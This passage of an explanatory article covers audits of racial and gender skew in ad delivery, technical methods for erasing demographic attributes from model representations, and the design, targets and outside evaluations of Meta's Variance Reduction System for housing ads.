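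The researchers then replaced the neutral ads with ads the colleges had used. The for-profit colleges' ads mostly showed Black people and the public colleges' ads mostly showed white people, so the researchers chose pictures that matched this pattern. The gap widened for every pair. For Strayer and Colorado State, for instance, it was 7 points in a test with neutral ads and 11 points in one with the colleges' own ads. An advertiser's choice of picture can therefore add to a skew that the platform would have produced anyway.

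In a third round, the researchers tested ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up a larger share of the audience for each of these ads than for the public college ad paired with it, and two of the differences were significant. The audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

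Qualifications are an unlikely explanation, because the colleges were not selective and the two ads in each pair went to the same list of voters. Interest is harder to rule out. Black users may have known more people who attended Strayer, or may have clicked on more for-profit college ads in the past because those colleges targeted them. Imana and colleagues reduced the influence of personal ties, but could not remove it, by avoiding elite colleges and choosing voters at random from a state with no special connection to the colleges. If the model was responding to past clicks, its predictions may have been accurate, but they would also have prolonged the effects of the colleges' earlier targeting.

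The audit is only indirect evidence that the system reconstructed race from proxies, because the inputs that separated Black from white users may also have predicted interest in a college independently of race.

### The limits of small test ads

Audits are expensive for researchers but small by the standards of advertising. The job-ad study cost almost $5,000 and took several months to prepare, and an earlier study of political ads cost up to $13,000, but each ad had a budget of only $20 to $50. Ali and colleagues found that an ad's budget can affect who sees it, so results from a $50 ad may not hold for an employer who spends $50,000.

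Ads in a pair can also compete with each other. If the trucking ad and the bus ad are both in the auction for Lee's next view, at most one can win. If Lee's score is slightly higher for the trucking ad, he sees that one, and the bus ad has to go to other people. A small difference in predictions could therefore become a larger difference between the audiences. Ads from two unrelated employers might never compete so directly.

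To test whether competition between their own ads was skewing delivery, Ali and colleagues generated 20 lists of a million random phone numbers each. Facebook matched about 220,000 users per list, so the researchers could keep the ads from competing by giving each a separate list. The skews were similar when the ads shared an audience, which suggests that this competition was not the main cause. The researchers could not run the same test for race because North Carolina did not have enough voters for many separate lists.

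Targeting both ads at the same audience also causes a statistical problem. The Z formula assumes that the two groups of viewers are independent, but some people may see both ads, and only the platform knows how many. Auditors use large lists to make this overlap less likely. They also avoid reusing lists, because a platform could learn from one test who responds to a certain kind of ad and use that information in the next.

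Some users are missing from the comparison. The race audits cover only Black and white registered voters in a few states. On Google Search, many people are not logged in, and Google labels their gender "unknown". Corpus and Koenecke point out that these people are more likely than other users to have left few traces online, which is associated with lower income, or to be non-binary. An audit that excludes them could find that an ad reached men and women equally without measuring whether it reached poorer people.

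Auditors also cannot tell from test ads why a gap occurred. Pairing the ads removes most of the effect of prices and of who is online, but it cannot separate the effect of a gender field from that of proxies or of each user's past clicks.

### What access would add

A platform could easily answer some of these questions. Before an auction, its models estimate how likely a user is to respond to each ad. If researchers could obtain those estimates for a list of 30,000 people, they would not have to infer them from the 1,500 who happened to see an ad. They could also compare predictions without the effects of budgets, prices or competition between their own ads. To test for reconstruction, they would also need to compare predictions from versions of the model with and without a particular input.

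According to the college study, existing transparency tools provide data about content but not about algorithms, and they don't let researchers run experiments. Imana and colleagues call for a standard interface through which researchers could examine an algorithm's outputs without learning about individual users. They note that platforms have sometimes worked with selected researchers, but without guaranteeing them full independence.

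The job-ad study proposes smaller changes that would make ordinary test ads more useful. LinkedIn could report the gender and age of an ad's audience, and platforms could charge auditors less for ads. The study acknowledges that advertisers might pretend to be auditors to get cheaper ads or information about competitors.

Privacy is a more serious objection to giving outsiders data, but existing protections do not always work well. LinkedIn would not report the size of audiences with fewer than 300 people, but the researchers got around this limit by combining targeting options and subtracting one estimate from another. The rule that hid counties with few viewers, on the other hand, removed much of the data they needed. They recommend differential privacy, a set of methods that add a controlled amount of random noise to published figures so that they reveal very little about any one person.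 Because auditors would know how much noise to expect, they could allow for it in their statistical tests.

Global Witness wants governments to require companies to assess the risk of discrimination, publish the results and accept audits by an independent regulator. Meta has an outside reviewer under the 2022 settlement, but the reviewer works from figures that Meta supplies and runs no test ads. Imana and colleagues suggest that test ads would make such a review more independent. A reviewer could use internal data to look for the cause of a skew, and test ads to check that the data match what users are shown.

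## Removing the attribute inside the model

Auditors see only what a model does, but the company that runs it can change how it works inside. A neural network converts a person's data into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and transforms that list through a series of layers until it reaches a prediction. A click model might reduce thousands of facts about Dana to 100 numbers and calculate her chance of clicking from those. If the 100 numbers carried no information about gender, the predictions would have the same distribution for women and men, whatever inputs the model started from. Researchers have tried to remove such information by training models to leave it out and by editing the numbers after training.

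### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training sets parts of a model against each other. For the click model, it would work like this:

1. An encoder turns each user's data into the 100 numbers.
2. A predictor uses the numbers to estimate the user's chance of clicking.
3. An adversary uses the same numbers to guess the user's gender.
4. The training process adjusts the predictor and the adversary to reduce their own errors. It adjusts the encoder to help the predictor and hinder the adversary.

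The encoder's adjustments aim to make this quantity as small as possible:

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

The engineer chooses λ, and a higher value puts more weight on hiding gender. After many rounds, the adversary may predict gender no better than chance, which suggests that the representation no longer contains it.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether it really had. They trained small networks on tweets to predict either whether the author had used a positive or negative emoji, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Meanwhile, an adversary tried to read the author's race, gender or age, and its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output:

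| Trait | Main task | New classifier's accuracy, no adversarial training | New classifier's accuracy, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Emoji | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race | Mention | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | Mention | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age | Mention | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0%, while the new classifier, which had the same design, scored 56.0% on the same tweets. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier scored 59.7%. The new classifier probably did better because it was trained on a fixed encoder, whereas the encoder had been trained only against one adversary as it was at each step. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's score to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task.

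Those networks were tiny by present standards, and the race labels came partly from dialect, which made race unusually easy to infer from the text. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B while teaching it to summarize hospital records. They tried to remove patients' race from the vector (list of numbers) for the last word-piece of the prompt, which a hospital might store or pass on. New classifiers trained afterwards to predict race from that vector did little better than chance, and the summaries remained useful. But race was still much easier to recover from the average of the vectors for the whole prompt. A language model uses the vectors for all the words as it writes, so removing race from one vector does not show that race has stopped affecting the summary.

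Some traits are also harder to remove than others. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), a study of voice recognition, adversarial training hid gender better than age or accent. Stronger adversarial training made the system worse at recognizing speakers.

An easier approach with a language model is to tell it to ignore the attribute. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such instructions mostly reduced race and gender bias, but moved the models' answers further from those the same models gave when they had no information about race or gender. Prompts that seem to work in simple tests can also fail in more realistic ones. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding details such as a description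 of the company's culture brought back race and gender biases of up to 12%.

### Erasing a direction

The other approach edits a representation after training. Early versions edited word vectors, which are similar for words used in similar contexts. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction. One method removed that direction from the vector of every word that should be neutral, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

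Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" after the edit. They had software sort the 1,000 words most strongly gendered before the edit into two clusters, without giving it any labels. The clusters matched the original gender associations of 92.5% of the words. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the edit. A second method, which tried to confine gender to one number during training, did no better on the classifier test, where accuracy was 96.5%. These tests used the most gendered words, so they provide less evidence about words with weaker associations.

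The gender direction was only one clue to gender. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes every clue available to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. Because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, every linear classifier gives men and women the same average score if the two groups have the same average on each of the 100 numbers. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent every linear classifier from predicting the attribute better than a fixed guess, as judged by any convex measure of error, a family that includes the measures most commonly used in training.

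LEACE first rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. It then removes the direction in which the groups' averages differ and reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalize the averages, this one changes the data least. This holds exactly for the data used to fit LEACE and approximately for new data.

The paper tested LEACE on short biographies, using representations from BERT, an older Google language model. Linear classifiers could no longer recover gender, while accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The researchers also compared how often the profession classifier correctly identified men and women in the same profession, such as male and female surgeons. The typical gap fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the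 gap rose to 15.8 points, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction. LEACE's guarantee allows this because it equalizes average scores for men and women overall, not within each profession.

### What a nonlinear reader can recover

Suppose that two numbers represent each user and that groups A and B are equally large:

| Users | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Half of group A | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
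| The other half of A | (1, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Half of group B | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| The other half of B | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The first number reveals the group, so LEACE replaces it with the overall average, zero. The second number already averages zero in both groups, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A linear model trained on the result can do no better than give everybody a 50% chance of belonging to A. But a rule that assigns people to A if their second number is more than 2 away from zero is right every time.

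Later layers of a network can apply such a rule. Many networks use a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a layer applies this step to the second number and to its negative, then adds the results, it gets 3 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B. A linear reader can then separate the groups perfectly.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses a four-label example to show that choosing the highest of several linear scores can be enough to reveal the removed attribute. Three labels are enough for the table above. If their scores are the second number, its negative, and a constant 2, the classifier gives the third label to everyone in B and nobody in A.

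*LEACE* left open whether a model could learn during training to get around linear erasure by storing an attribute nonlinearly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that this happened in an image model, DINOv2. They trained it to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. During training, they used LEACE to erase the background at the ninth layer. They then tested how well classifiers could identify the background from the model's internal representations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the ninth layer, the original linear classifier scored 0.44 and a newly fitted one 0.59, but a nonlinear classifier scored above 0.98. Within two layers, the linear classifiers could identify the background again.

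The average representation was the same for both backgrounds, but the numbers varied around it differently, much like the second number in the table. When the researchers erased the background at the last layer instead, the nonlinear reader failed too. A background is also not a demographic trait, but *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports a similar result for patients' sex in models that read chest X-rays. After LEACE, a nonlinear reader scored 0.994 for sex on one model. Removing linear information about age still reduced the age-related disparity in the models' results.

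Nonlinear erasure is harder because many kinds of nonlinear classifier could recover the attribute. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) could block particular kinds, but the protection did not extend to others. Newer methods do better. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers to near chance in some tests by keeping fewer dimensions of the representation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also reports strong protection, and a better trade-off between protection and usefulness in more capable language models, whose representations keep different concepts more separate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee, but only under stated conditions on the whole population. All these methods need labels for people's groups to fit the eraser, which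 would be a problem for Facebook in the case of race.

### The cost when groups differ

Even perfect erasure has a drawback if the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B would apply for a trucking job if they saw the ad. A perfect score would be 1 for everyone who would apply and 0 for everyone else, so it would average 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B. Linear erasure requires equal averages. Subtracting 0.4 from every score in A achieves this, but people who would apply then score 0.6 in A and 1 in B, so their scores reveal their group.

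*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. When the outcome and the attribute are associated, linear erasure across the whole population must either destroy the linear information about the outcome or leave the attribute readable among people with the same outcome. This may be why the gap between male and female surgeons partly returned after LEACE. The paper proposes erasing only the differences among people with the same outcome. On chest X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. The method leaves the overall difference between groups in place by design, so it would not give the trucking ad an evenly balanced audience.

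Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a limit that applies to any method, linear or not. If a representation contains no information about the group, a yes-or-no rule based on it selects the same share of each group. Call this share r, and let p_A and p_B be the groups' base rates, the shares for whom "yes" would be correct. If 60 of 100 people in A would apply and the platform selects 50, at least 10 of its decisions must be wrong. In general:

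error_A ≥ |p_A − r| and error_B ≥ |p_B − r|, so error_A + error_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

For the trucking ad, the two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points:

| Share selected from each group | Lowest possible error in A | Lowest possible error in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 40 points |
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 60 points |

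At least one group therefore has an error rate of 20% or more. The bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a minority is high. If B made up 5% of users, the overall error rate in the first row would be 2%.

The bound matters less when the outcome is rare. With click rates of 4% and 2%, it only requires the error rates to add up to at least two percentage points. It also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If an employer's records reflect past discrimination against women, some predictions that count as errors may be improvements on those records.

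Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured the cost in practice. They found that most well-known methods failed to remove demographic information, so for their main tests they used one that did remove most of it. These are their results for Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from US census records:

| Model | Accuracy of ranking (0.5 is chance) | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
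|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Group removed overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Group removed among people with the same outcome | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The last column compares how often the model wrongly accepts or rejects members of each group. Removing information about group membership overall nearly equalized selection rates but widened the gap in error rates. Removing it among people with the same outcome narrowed both gaps and reduced accuracy less. This approach can still lead to leveling down, where the groups become equal because results get worse for the better-served group without improving for the other.

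### Equal results from a rule that cannot see the group

Some methods use the attribute during training to equalize results but withhold it when the model makes decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that such a model has to act through proxies. It can raise the share of women it selects only by favoring people whose other data resemble women's.

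In their invented hiring data, men average 11 years of experience and women 5. Past employers hired on experience alone, and women tend to have longer hair. A method of this kind nearly equalized hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have qualified them.

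The researchers then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The applicants' other information predicted gender only slightly better than chance. In the half of the data kept for testing, the method changed 43 students from admission to rejection. Five of them were women, whose other data looked more typical of men.

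Lipton and colleagues would instead set a separate cutoff score for each group. If a school wants to admit 30% of each, it takes the 30% of women and the 30% of men with the highest predicted chance of success. Nobody loses a place to a lower-scoring person of the same gender, and they prove that no other rule with the same selection rates is more accurate. In the admissions data, the method without access to gender could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate cutoffs could make the rates almost equal while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point by comparison. However, the proof assumes that the school knows each person's true chance of success, and real estimates may be less reliable for one group than another. Like population averaging, separate cutoffs require the school to know each person's group.

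Neither method addresses why women in the hiring example have less experience. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticizes attempts to equalize a measured result without considering what caused the disparity, and warns that such attempts may make the underlying injustice worse.

Someone can accept the evidence about hair length and still object to separate cutoffs for men and women, because they can give two applicants with identical records different decisions, while a rule that does not use gender would treat both the same. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider separate cutoffs a form of discrimination and that US law may forbid them. They also say that designing a rule in advance to be fair, then applying it to everyone alike, fits well with the Supreme Court's ruling in Ricci v. DeStefano, a 2009 case about firefighters' promotion exams.

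The hair-length rule also satisfies this principle, but it rejects well-qualified women for having short hair. And if the other data fully reveal gender, a rule that doesn't use gender directly can exactly reproduce separate cutoffs for men and women. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a rule should then be no less legally suspect than the separate cutoffs. The objection is therefore a better argument against adjusting for group at all than for making the same adjustment through proxies.

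## Correcting the outcome: Meta's Variance Reduction System

Separate cutoffs equalize results by using each person's group. Meta wanted to even up the audiences of housing ads without giving its system that information. Its June 2022 settlement with the US government required it to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for this purpose, and Meta launched the VRS in January 2023.

### From barring inputs to limiting a result

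The 2022 settlement kept part of the older approach. It ended Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and barred Meta from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that directly described a protected trait. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed (Reuters, 2022). The new element was a numerical limit on the difference between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that actually saw it.

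Limiting skew in the outcome addresses causes that removing inputs cannot, such as other advertisers' bids. Meta designed the VRS to reduce skew whatever its source, because it found the sources hard to tell apart. Meta also says in its white paper that people's own preferences may reflect past injustice, for example in the US housing market, so even an accurate and carefully built model could still produce skew. The drawback is that the system treats a harmless difference in taste like a harmful stereotype.

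The parties did not agree on targets until January 2023. Later that year, Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The first version covered gender and estimated race. Meta planned to add age, the subject of older workers' 2018 complaint, but the settlement's targets don't include it.

### Two ratios and their difference

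An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits its targeting and has received at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The VRS compares two figures for each group in that audience:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

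Variance, in the settlement's sense, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ × Σ_g | eligible ratio of g − delivery ratio of g |

Suppose the eligible ratios for an apartment ad are 50% men and 50% women, but men receive 40% of its impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, moving 100 of them from women to men would bring the variance to zero. Halving the sum avoids counting each moved impression twice.

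For race, Meta uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. If their eligible ratios are 15%, 20%, 55% and 10%, and their delivery ratios are 10%, 15%, 65% and 10%, the variance is again 10%.

The eligible ratio counts impressions, so people who see many ads count for more. If 500 men and 500 women are eligible, and last month each man saw 200 ads and each woman saw 300, women's eligible ratio is 60%. The baseline therefore depends partly on how Meta delivered other ads. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators, recommends goals that don't depend on past delivery.

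The baseline also takes the advertiser's targeting as given. If the trucking company in Ohio uploads a list of its 400 drivers and nearly all of them are men, the eligible audience is nearly all men, and the VRS will try to show the ad to a similar mix. Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) defend this choice in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, pointing out that Meta already restricts targeting for these ads and that its ranking algorithms have no influence on whom an advertiser targets. They add that if everyone in the targeted audience counts as qualified, the rule gives qualified people equal chances regardless of group. That reading is hard to apply to an ad open to every adult in Ohio, most of whom have no license to drive a truck.

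### The control loop

The VRS corrects an ad in batches of impressions:

1. When the ad starts running, the system leaves the first batch alone and counts the viewers by gender and by race, which it estimates with BISG.
2. The system adds random noise to the counts, to protect privacy, and works out which groups have received less than their eligible ratio.
3. In each later auction, a learned module called the controller receives that information and a summary of the potential viewer's past behavior. It decides whether to raise the ad's bid.
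4. A multiplier changes the bid, and the auction goes ahead as usual.
5. After another batch, the system counts again and updates the controller's information.

In the earlier auction example, Dana saw the shoe ad because its total value was 0.18 and the trucking ad's was 0.12. If women have received too few impressions of the trucking ad and the controller applies a multiplier of 1.8, the trucking ad's total value rises to 1.8 × 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.20, and Dana sees it instead. Meta leaves the predicted click rate at 1% but reduces its influence on the result.

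Timmaraju and colleagues chose a fixed upward multiplier that would lift a housing ad to the top of an auction about 40% of the time. They also tested a version that lowers the bid whenever the controller decides not to raise it, using a multiplier that sends the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. In that version, a multiplier of 0.2 would cut the trucking ad's value for Lee from 0.32 to 0.08, and he would see the shoe ad instead.

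The controller receives only coarse information. For gender, it receives the direction of the gap but not its size, so it responds the same way whether women have 49% or 20% of the impressions against a baseline of 50%. Gender and race have separate controllers, and the system raises the bid only if both controllers signal an increase. If Meta combines this rule with the version that lowers bids, the system lowers the bid when the two signals differ. A Black woman could then be less likely to see an apartment ad that has reached too few women but more than the baseline share of Black users.

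Noise is a bigger problem for small ads. Suppose each batch contains 100 impressions from one group and the noise typically shifts that count by 10. After one batch, the typical error is 10%. After 25 batches, the errors have partly canceled out, leaving a typical error of 50 in a count of 2,500, or 2%. In a blog post introducing the system, Meta (2023) listed low-volume ads among the technical challenges, along with delays between measuring an audience and acting on the measurement.

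### How the controller finds women without a gender field

The controller must raise the bid for women without receiving any individual's gender or race, so it learns how from the behavior summaries. These summaries come from a model that Meta trains to predict clicks without features that directly contain or derive from the protected traits.

To train the controller, Meta reruns logged auctions in a simulator and raises bids at random. Suppose women are the under-served group, and ten raised bids show the ad to seven women and three men. The controller's reward is 7 − 3 = 4, plus noise. The controller receives the ten summaries and this reward, but not which viewers were women. It must score each summary so that the ten scores add up to about 4.

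One batch provides almost no information about any single viewer. But over thousands of batches, summaries typical of women tend to appear when the total is high, and their scores rise toward +1, while the scores of summaries typical of men fall toward −1. If 80% of the people with a kind of summary are women, its score should settle near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In a live auction, the controller raises the bid when the score is above zero.

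This score is an estimate of gender from other data, the P(d | X) in the averaging identity. The VRS therefore relies on proxy reconstruction. If Meta removed all information about gender from the summaries, every viewer would get the same score, and the controller would have no basis for favoring one viewer over another. Meta concedes in its white paper that the summaries probably have "some correlation" with demographic traits, though it stresses that many other things also affect behavior.

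This learning is possible despite the noise, which hides any one person's contribution to a count but averages out over many batches. Timmaraju and colleagues rely on this averaging when they train the controller.

Because the controller works through proxies, it has the same weakness as the hiring rule that gave credit for long hair. When an ad has reached too few women, the system raises the bid for a man whose browsing resembles women's but not for a woman whose browsing resembles men's. The ad's totals can therefore be right even when the system misjudges many of the people counted in them.

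Meta tested the system on live ads for two weeks. The figures below show how far it reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%, compared with ads it left alone:

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These are relative reductions. If 40 of every 100 ads had exceeded the limit for gender, the better version would have left nine or ten above it. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the weaker live results to the infrastructure needed to run the system and to differences between the simulator and real auctions. They don't explain why race was harder than gender, but the system has to estimate race, and it uses four racial groups compared with two for gender.

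The reductions in the live system were also large enough to suggest that, after Meta had removed the obvious features, summaries learned from clicks still carried a good deal of information about gender and race and could act as proxies for them. Raising every bid equally could have shifted the audience somewhat, by winning viewers who cost more, but the controller was built to distinguish between viewers.

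### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement doesn't require every ad to meet the limit. It sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within 10% or within 5%. The targets rose in stages and reached their final level at the end of 2023, according to the Justice Department. Meta named a consulting firm, Guidehouse, as independent reviewer with the government's consent. The results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and the first report by Guidehouse, published in June 2023:

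| Measure | First target | First result | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all of these targets, and slightly lower ones for ads with at least 300 impressions. The reports don't include how many ads would have met the limits without the VRS, so we can't tell from the table alone how much the system achieved.

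Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. The match rules out errors in the final arithmetic but not in the totals, because Guidehouse had no data on individual viewers from the reporting period. To test the earlier steps, the firm invented a set of users and ads and ran Meta's procedures on them. It found that Meta's sampling of eligible audiences, usually about 6,000 people per ad per day, worked like random sampling.

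Some of Guidehouse's other findings show that the results depend on technical choices. In the invented data, coverage changed with the BISG probability required to assign someone a race. Guidehouse considered the 50% threshold reasonable because it is commonly used. Meta also leaves some impressions out of the calculation, such as those of people whose sex or location it doesn't know. Guidehouse calculated that the problems it found in the real data were too small to change the verdict.

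The agreement required Meta to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes about it. But compliance meant reaching the percentages in the table. Imana and colleagues say that Guidehouse, the reviewer, received no information about what the correction cost advertisers. They also note that Meta pays Guidehouse.

### A test from outside

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice, once with a housing label and once without. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. With six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and gender, they had 36 pairs.

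The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the label and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. There was less to correct for gender, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 unlabeled ads. The researchers saw the system begin to take effect a few hours into an ad's run.

The researchers could not look up the eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the labeled ads, which was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This is somewhat circular, because ads will usually be close to their own average. The accounts that Meta matched to the researchers' lists provide a partial check. Their make-up was within a percentage point of these figures for race and the same for gender. An error of a percentage point or two in the baseline would not overturn the result for race.

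The two copies of each ad ran on different lists so that they would not bid against each other. They may therefore have faced different competitors, which is one reason the researchers repeated each test three times.

The housing label may also do more than switch on the VRS, since Meta has removed some demographic features from its delivery models for housing, job and credit ads. A smaller experiment helps to separate the two changes. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad with each label and compared the share of Black users:

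| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The job and credit labels shifted the audience only slightly, and its variance stayed above 10%. If removing features had produced most of the correction, these labels should have produced it too. This evidence is limited because it comes from one ad and three audiences, but it is the closest available test of how removing features affected delivery.

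Meta also voluntarily applies the VRS to job and credit ads, but it has no legal duty to meet the targets set for housing ads there. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta uses looser standards for job and credit ads and recommend that it publish those standards.

Mean reach was 9.82% lower with the housing label, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher. These are largely the same finding, because spending the same $20 to reach 9.82% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. Meta had said in its white paper that the kind of multiplier the VRS adjusts does "not necessarily change how much advertisers pay", since the final price also depends on competing ads, but advertisers in these tests paid more for each person reached.

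Balancing an ad's audience unavoidably reduces its reach when one group costs more to reach. If it costs one cent to show an ad to a man and two cents to show it to a woman, $20 can reach either 2,000 men or about 667 men and 667 women. The second audience is a third smaller, but women benefit because 667 of them now see the ad.

### What the terms permit and what Meta has done

In other cases, equalizing delivery benefits nobody. If an apartment ad reaches 600 men and 400 women from an audience that is half men and half women, a platform can equalize the numbers by withholding the ad from 200 of the men. The settlement permits this leveling down because no target requires an ad to keep its total number of impressions or viewers.

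There is some evidence that the VRS can reduce the number of viewers in both groups. This happened in four of the six comparisons for the hair-product ad (all three for gender and one of the three for race). The sample is small, and the results don't show that Meta intended the losses. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring the VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as an ad would have received without it.

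The other gaps they identify are in the terms, and nobody has shown that Meta exploits them. One is that the terms count impressions instead of people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, each group has half the impressions, so the variance from an even baseline is zero. The outside test found that labeled ads reached fewer people overall, but it did not show that Meta was balancing its figures by showing ads to the same few people repeatedly.

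A larger gap is that an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much toward the target as one with a million. The final target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. In a sample of about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions between them, Imana and colleagues found that the 19% of ads with the most impressions accounted for 78.9% of the total. A platform could leave those ads uncorrected and still meet the target, provided that every other ad complied. If it sampled the 19% at random instead, only about 19% of impressions would be uncorrected.

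The researchers assume that housing ads vary in size as political ads do. They don't claim that Meta leaves out large ads, and Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence that it doesn't. In mid-2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. Ads with between 300 and 1,000 impressions must therefore have done worse, as one would expect if the system needs time to correct an audience. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, and the reports described here give no separate figures for very large ads.

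The limit is loose for small groups. If Black users account for 10% of the eligible impressions and white users receive all of that share instead, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, so an apartment ad that no Black user sees would count as compliant.

Because the VRS measures race and gender separately, it can also miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose an eligible audience consists of equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If only Black women and white men see the ad, in equal numbers, the variances for race and gender are both zero, even though no Black men or white women saw it. Ebadolahi criticizes the VRS for not addressing such combinations, or traits such as disability and national origin.

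### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with that of a single $20 ad under the VRS. In the large majority of their 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

One likely reason is that a split campaign uses each person's group directly, while the VRS estimates it from behavior. Within each campaign, the delivery system can also optimize for the cheapest and most responsive viewers without affecting the balance between groups. Separate cutoffs have a similar advantage over a rule that relies on proxies.

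The experiment shows that the VRS costs more than necessary. It doesn't show that fairness adds no cost, because it didn't include an uncorrected ad for comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If it costs one cent to reach a man and two cents to reach a woman, spending $10 on each group reaches 1,000 men and 500 women. To reach equal numbers, the advertiser would have to spend twice as much on women as on men.

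A landlord could not use this method on Meta's platforms because Meta forbids targeting housing ads by gender. Most advertisers also don't know the race of the people they want to reach. Imana and colleagues therefore suggest that Meta split budgets on advertisers' behalf. Meta already offers tools that automatically divide a budget between parts of a campaign, and it estimates race for the VRS.

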